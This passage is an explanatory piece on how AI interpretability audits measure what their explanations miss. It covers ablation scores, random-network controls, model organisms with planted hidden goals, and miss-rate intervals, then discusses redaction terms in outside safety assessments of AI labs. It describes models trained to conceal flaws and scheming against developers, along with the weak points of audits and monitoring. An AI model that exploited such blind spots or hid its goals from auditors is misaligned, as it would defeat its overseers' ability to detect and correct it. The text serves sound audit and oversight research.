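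A disclosure can describe an omission without revealing whether it matters. One way to find out is to keep only the components that the explanation names, replace all the others with uninformative values such as their averages, and see whether the behaviour survives. If $B(M)$ measures the behaviour in the full model, $B(E)$ the behaviour when only the explanation's components keep their values, and $B(\varnothing)$ the behaviour when no component does, the share that the explanation preserves is

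$\dfrac{B(E) - B(\varnothing)}{B(M) - B(\varnothing)}$.

Suppose a model refuses 90 percent of harmful requests, but only 10 percent when all its internal values are replaced with their averages. An auditor attributes the refusals to 12 features. If the model refuses 50 percent of the requests when only those 12 features keep their original values, the explanation accounts for (50 − 10)/(90 − 10), or half, of the behaviour. The other half depends on something the explanation omits.

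The replaced components have to include the reconstruction error. If the auditor leaves the error in place, it may carry enough information to produce refusals by itself, and the auditor would then wrongly attribute those refusals to the 12 features. The choice of replacement also affects the score. Lan and colleagues note that altered inputs can push a model outside its normal range, and that measuring raw output scores instead of probabilities can change which components seem most important. A report should therefore give results for more than one kind of replacement.

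An explanation that passes one test can fail the opposite one, which removes the 12 features and keeps everything else. If refusals stay near 90 percent after the removal, other components can produce them, and a developer who deleted the 12 features would change very little.

Even a perfect score wouldn't confirm the labels, since features can carry information that their labels omit. The test also works only if there is a behaviour to preserve. When an auditor claims that a model has no hidden goal, there is no behaviour to reproduce. The nearest substitute is to probe the reconstruction error for signs of such a goal.

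### Running the method on a random model

A method that finds convincing explanations in an untrained network may find them in any network. To check for this, researchers take a network of the same design, give it random weights, and repeat the whole procedure, including the labelling and scoring. Méloux and colleagues cite a study in which heat maps looked much the same for random and trained networks. SAEs can also produce plausible features from a network with random weights.

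An SAE can find real features even in a random network. The network still receives real text, and different words produce different activations, so a feature can fire on Arabic script, but this isn't evidence that the network learned anything. If labels score 0.80 on average for the trained model and 0.72 for the random one, most of the score comes from the text and the method, and reporting 0.80 alone would badly overstate what the researchers discovered about the model.

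Researchers can randomise a control model by drawing new weights or by shuffling the trained ones, which keeps their overall sizes. A report should state which they used, because activations in a network with new random weights may be much larger or smaller than normal, and the method could fail for that reason alone. For a text readout such as an NLA, a similar control would supply activations from unrelated prompts. If the descriptions mentioned a test just as often, the mentions would come from the readout method and wouldn't show that the model suspected a test.

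The random-model control detects false explanations but can't measure omissions. A method could correctly find nothing in a random network and still miss most of the flaws in a trained one.

### Planting known flaws

Researchers can measure omissions with model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. If they train 20, each with a different flaw, and an auditor who doesn't know the flaws finds 14 of them, the auditor's miss rate is 30 percent.

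Twenty models are too few to pin the rate down. If the true miss rate is $m$ and the results are independent, the probability of exactly $k$ misses is

$\dbinom{20}{k} m^k (1 - m)^{20 - k}$.

If $m$ were 12 percent, six or more misses would occur only about 2.5 percent of the time. If $m$ were 54 percent, six or fewer misses would be equally unlikely. The 95 percent interval for $m$ therefore runs from roughly 12 to 54 percent. With 200 flaws and the same share of misses, it would narrow to about 24 to 37 percent.

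The width of the interval affects how much an auditor can conclude from a clean result. If an auditor starts with a 10 percent probability that a model is flawed and the method never raises false alarms, a clean result lowers the probability to 3.2 percent at a miss rate of 30 percent. With the miss rates at the ends of the interval, the probability would be 1.3 or 5.7 percent. Researchers also need to test the method on unflawed models to check for false alarms. If it raises none on 20 such models, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 15 percent, by the $3/n$ rule.

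The calculation counts separate flaws rather than models, because models that share a flaw provide partly repeated evidence. AuditBench, for example, has 56 models but only 14 hidden behaviours. Anthropic's wider transcript scan was tested against even fewer cases. It found all four incidents that Anthropic already knew about, but that result is compatible with a miss rate of up to 60 percent, and Anthropic designed the scan after studying those incidents.

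The interval accounts only for sampling error. It applies to natural flaws only if they are as easy to find as planted ones, and there are good reasons to doubt this. AuditBench suggests that the narrow training used to plant a flaw may leave clearer traces. Researchers can plant only flaws they can describe, and feature labels and text readouts are most likely to cover concepts that people already have words for. Researchers also test whether the planting worked and discard models in which they can't bring out the flaw, which removes the flaws that would be hardest to detect. An auditor who knows that most of the models are flawed will also search harder than one who expects to find nothing.

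Some planted flaws are harder to find than natural ones. For example, researchers trained the AuditBench models not to confess, while a model with an accidental flaw may not conceal it. Overall, though, a miss rate measured on planted flaws is probably too low. If the auditor in the example missed natural flaws twice as often, a clean result would leave a 6.3 percent probability of a flaw, which is outside the range the interval suggested.

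Developers can reduce the bias by having a separate team choose the flaws after the auditors have settled on their method, and by mixing the flawed examples into ordinary training instead of adding them at the end. Reporting results by type of flaw also helps, because an overall score of 14 out of 20 doesn't show that a method found 9 of 10 odd habits but only 5 of 10 hidden goals. Developers can also test the audit on the few natural flaws that come to light after release, by rerunning it on a stored copy of the model to see whether it would have caught them.

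### A claim that states its limits

The sentence "no deception features were active" leaves out which features the auditor checked, how active they had to be, and whether they respond when a model lies. With invented figures, a fuller version might read:

"We read layer 30 at every token of 500 responses about business negotiations, excluding tool calls. None of the 14 features with labels about lying or deception exceeded 5 percent of its maximum activation. When we told the model to lie in 100 similar conversations, at least one of these features exceeded that level in 60. The SAE explained 82 percent of the variance in these activations, and we did not search the remaining 18 percent."

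This version lets readers calculate an upper bound on the rate of lying. The $3/n$ rule alone would give 0.6 percent of responses, but the features detect only 60 percent of lies, so the bound rises to 1 percent. It applies only to similar conversations, not to other subjects or tool calls, and only if lies the model tells on its own activate the features as often as lies it is instructed to tell.

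The report should also state who the user appeared to be. Krywko reports an experiment in which Transluce varied the user's identity while keeping the tasks the same. Models answered more cautiously when the user appeared to be an employee of an AI company. The effects were small on average, but an auditor who writes prompts as an employee may see unusually cautious behaviour.

An executive summary has no room for the full disclosure, but it could say in one sentence, "We saw no sign of deception in 500 negotiation responses, using a method that missed 40 of 100 lies we had told the model to tell." A reader who remembers only that sentence will still know that the method often misses lies.

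### Withheld evidence and redaction terms

Some disclosures conflict with confidentiality. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it had failed to notice. METR's reviewers read an internal version with examples that the public version left out. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain that these examples made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

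The reviewers' best guess was still that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because the safeguards or alignment training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. The withheld examples changed their view of a safeguard but not their overall conclusion. Readers of the public report could have agreed that risk was low while trusting the monitoring too much, and that mistake would matter more as models became more capable.

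The omission didn't involve interpretability, but here too a summary left out individual cases that pointed to a weakness. Outsiders learned of it partly because Anthropic let the review be published. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but Jurkovic and colleagues state that it made no redactions and that none of their conclusions changed.

Anthropic has since given six METR staff access close to that of its own risk team. Under the terms it announced in October 2026, it can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed letting the company redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. Krywko quotes two critics. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited AI companies, thinks that reserving any right to redact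 defeats the purpose. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, expects redaction to become "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR shared its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can't check the reasoning, but they know where it depends on evidence they haven't seen.

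METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was published under the same rights. METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought Anthropic's models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. A statement about redactions can be as short as one sentence, as in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies. It states that no further redacted information was important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it.

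OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names METR, Transluce, Goodfire and Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive.

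Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one such agreement. During the six-week pilot, Transluce can ask for more access, and it will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce's staff will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but Transluce may not publish any results about such models. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings. Transluce will document its operating conditions using AEF-1, a standard for evaluators. This is one of the few AI audits in which an adopted standard governs disclosure.

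The ban on results about internal models is the most serious of these limits, because a public report can't reveal flaws in a model it isn't allowed to cover. Apollo Research has a right that partly makes up for such limits, which its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency", the freedom to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Less than three weeks after that announcement, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, possibly so much that Apollo couldn't determine whether models would act against users.

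Confidentiality is a good reason to withhold some items. Published test prompts can end up in a later model's training data, and details of an SAE's training text may reveal a company's methods. Confidentiality is a much weaker reason to withhold the number of layers read, the share of a graph removed by pruning or the miss rate on planted flaws. A developer that withholds something important can name the type of evidence, give the reason and let an evaluator who has seen it state whether it changes the conclusion.

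### Length, targets and false comfort

Most of the figures in these twelve disclosures apply to a whole audit and would fit on one page. Detailed examples are needed only for the few features that a conclusion depends on, and the rest can go in a data file. Lan and colleagues also want guidelines to set minimum requirements and otherwise leave researchers free. Giving all twelve disclosures for every feature and graph would bury the findings. Chiodo makes a similar complaint about audits, arguing that auditors with a million documents get no more done than auditors with none, and that they mainly need access to people.

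When developers must report a figure, they have a reason to improve it, even in ways that don't make the audit better. A developer could raise the average FVE by including easy text, raise a graph's replacement score by using a tool that takes shorter paths, or lower the miss rate by planting flaws that its tools find easily. The risk is smaller when outsiders choose the prompts and flaws after the developer has settled on its tools and thresholds, and when a report includes measures that are hard to improve together. For example, keeping more nodes in a graph raises completeness but makes the graph harder to understand.

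Precise figures can reassure readers more than they should. Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can give a study a false sense of rigour. Lin and Liu cite a misleading result from a study by Makelov and colleagues, in which changing the direction thought to represent a feature had the expected effect on the model, but so did changing a direction at right angles to it. An accurate report of the first result alone would have given readers no good reason to believe that the feature was the cause. For the same reason, a report that gives a miss rate of 30 percent should also give its interval and describe the planted flaws.

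No public experiment seems to have tested whether fuller disclosure leads readers to better conclusions. Some AuditBench agents did worse after reading summaries of test conversations, so the benefit should not be assumed. Researchers could test it by giving two groups of auditors the same results for models with known flaws, including the disclosures for only one group, and comparing how often each group wrongly clears a model.
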